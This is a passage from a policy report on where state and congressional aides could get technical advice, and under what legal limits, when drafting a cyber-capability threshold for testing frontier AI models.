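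His group then directed the proposal at the Pentagon's AI office, and it passed. Carson later discovered that DARPA had started a programme on the same problem anyway, and he gives years of advocacy much of the credit. This is one advocate's account, and DARPA may have had its own reasons for the work. If he is right, persistence can influence DARPA's research, but it took years and the help of a member of Congress, and a state aide with a bill due in March has neither.

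DARPA is not barred from advising just because it has no regulatory task, and one of its former directors thought its programmes should inform policymakers. But no one at the agency has the job of turning research results into legal thresholds. A manager who did so for one state could soon get the same request from several others.

### Whom the aide could ask

The aide needs to know which abilities to measure, how to run a reliable test and where to set the pass mark. She would also like to know whether her mark would cover the same models as the NSA's.

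A DARPA manager, if he got permission, could explain why testers should compare a model with existing hacking tools, and how long a test must run before a failure means anything. If he were refused permission, rule writers would lose less than they might fear, because much of what he would draw on is already public, including the design of the AI Cyber Challenge and the research plan for AI Forge.

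The NSA knows more about how real attackers work than a congressional aide drafting AI safety rules would. Under Hegseth's memorandum, the defence intelligence agencies' own liaison staff can still handle legislative contacts, supervised by the Pentagon's legislative affairs office. If the agencies agreed to help, they could send the aide the published guidance and perhaps a general description of which steps in an attack are hardest. They could not share the benchmark used to test models or its pass mark, or a particular model's results if those were classified.

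CAISI is probably the best federal office to try first. It belongs to the Commerce Department, so the Pentagon's approval rule does not apply. Its staff evaluate models and could explain how such tests go wrong without discussing secrets. They probably could not share information that companies gave them in confidence. The administration's opposition to state laws may also make CAISI's staff cautious, particularly now that some of them report informally to the White House.

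A specialist at an FFRDC, one of the non-profit centres that do technical work for the government, might be able to give more detail. The staff are not federal employees, but a centre's agreement with its sponsor, often the Pentagon, determines whether it can work for a state. If the sponsor agreed, the state could commission an unclassified study. The centre should not use federal money to promote the bill, because Section 1913 covers money spent "directly or indirectly".

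The National Guard is the easiest defence organisation for the aide to reach. A state's Guard usually answers to its governor, and under Executive Order 13549 its commander, the adjutant general, is among the state personnel who can receive clearances. An officer working for the governor is also less likely to need Hegseth's approval than one on federal duty. K105 reported that Kentucky's Guard told legislators about its expanding cybersecurity mission. A Guard cyber team could explain what an attacker must do to get from a water company's office computers to its pumps, which would help the aide decide what a test should include. However, the team is less likely to have tested a frontier model before release.

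A professor with DARPA funding can speak more freely. She could recommend a particular test, criticise the draft and support the bill, as long as she lobbied on her own time and without grant money. CSLDF warns that scientists who work for a state or receive its money may face additional restrictions, which could affect professors at public universities. A research contract may also limit what she can disclose. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), officials can share model assessments with "researchers" where appropriate, so she might have seen some of the NSA's results, but she could not pass on any that were classified.

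Retired officials can give opinions on a bill without anyone's approval, but they are still bound by the secrecy agreements they signed for their clearances and may have to submit anything they write about their former work for review. Their knowledge also goes out of date, so a tester who left the NSA this year would probably be more useful on a cyber threshold than a general who retired before ChatGPT was released.

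So the aide could get good advice on what to measure and how, most easily from CAISI, the professor and the Guard. She still would not know the NSA's pass mark, so she could not tell whether the state and federal governments would cover the same models. These experts also could not tell her the correct pass mark as a technical fact, because it depends on how much risk the state is willing to accept.

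She can write the bill so that it does not depend on the missing number. It could specify a public test and have a civilian state office propose the pass mark, take comments and revise it as models improve. It could also require the office to consider any federal assessment that becomes public. If the state could not afford to run the tests, the bill could cover only developers above a computing threshold and require them to pay for independent cyber tests. The threshold would miss small models that are good at hacking, but the state could apply it without secret information.

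### A congressional aide with the same question

A U.S. senator's aide who wanted a cyber threshold would face more formal rules than the state aide but would have much more power to get an answer.

| | State senate aide | Congressional aide |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-lobbying statute | Allows technical answers | Allows technical answers and, on the Justice Department's reading, direct advocacy of the administration's position |
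| White House clearance | Does not cover state bills | Covers agency views on federal bills, with an exemption for drafting help |
| Pentagon approval | Needed for official contact with the senator | Needed for all official contact |
| Secret information | The senator needs a federal sponsor | Members of Congress need no clearance, and some aides hold one |
| Power to demand an answer | None over federal agencies | Hearings, subpoenas, budgets and the annual defence bill |

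The exemption for drafting help is especially useful. OMB's circular lets an agency draft a bill for a member of Congress or a committee without clearing the text, as long as the agency explains in the cover letter that its help does not commit it or the administration to a position. The agency must tell OMB about the request while working on it and send OMB a copy of the finished draft. So the White House could not use the circular to require its approval of a cyber threshold that the NSA had drafted for a senator. The Pentagon's legislative affairs office could still delay the draft, because Hegseth's memorandum also covers drafting help.

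Formal opinions are harder to get. If OMB objects to an agency's view of a pending bill, the circular lets the agency keep its view but requires it to include OMB's advice in its report to Congress, so legislators can see the disagreement. Vought's 2025 memorandum emphasizes resolving differences before anything leaves the executive branch more than the circular does, and describes clearance as a way to make testimony agree with the administration's policy. A congressional aide who reads a cleared letter should therefore ask the agency's specialists for the technical evidence behind it.

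Defence employees must also be careful about advocacy. The Justice Department's 2005 opinion quotes a provision of the 1996 defence spending act that barred using the act's funds to influence congressional action on pending legislation. Appeals courts held that such wording stopped union representatives in the department from lobbying Congress on official time, even though another law would have let them. Answering an aide's question neutrally is much safer than campaigning for a bill, but the provision gives nervous staff another reason to say as little as possible.

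The greatest difference is that Congress can insist on an answer. The intelligence committees could question the NSA about its threshold in private, and Congress could order the agency in the defence bill to produce an unclassified version. A state with a sympathetic representative therefore has another way to get advice, because the representative could put the state aide's questions to the department and ask for answers that the state can publish. An answer might still take months and contain very little, but a department that depends on Congress for its money would find the representative's request harder to ignore than an email from a state senate office.
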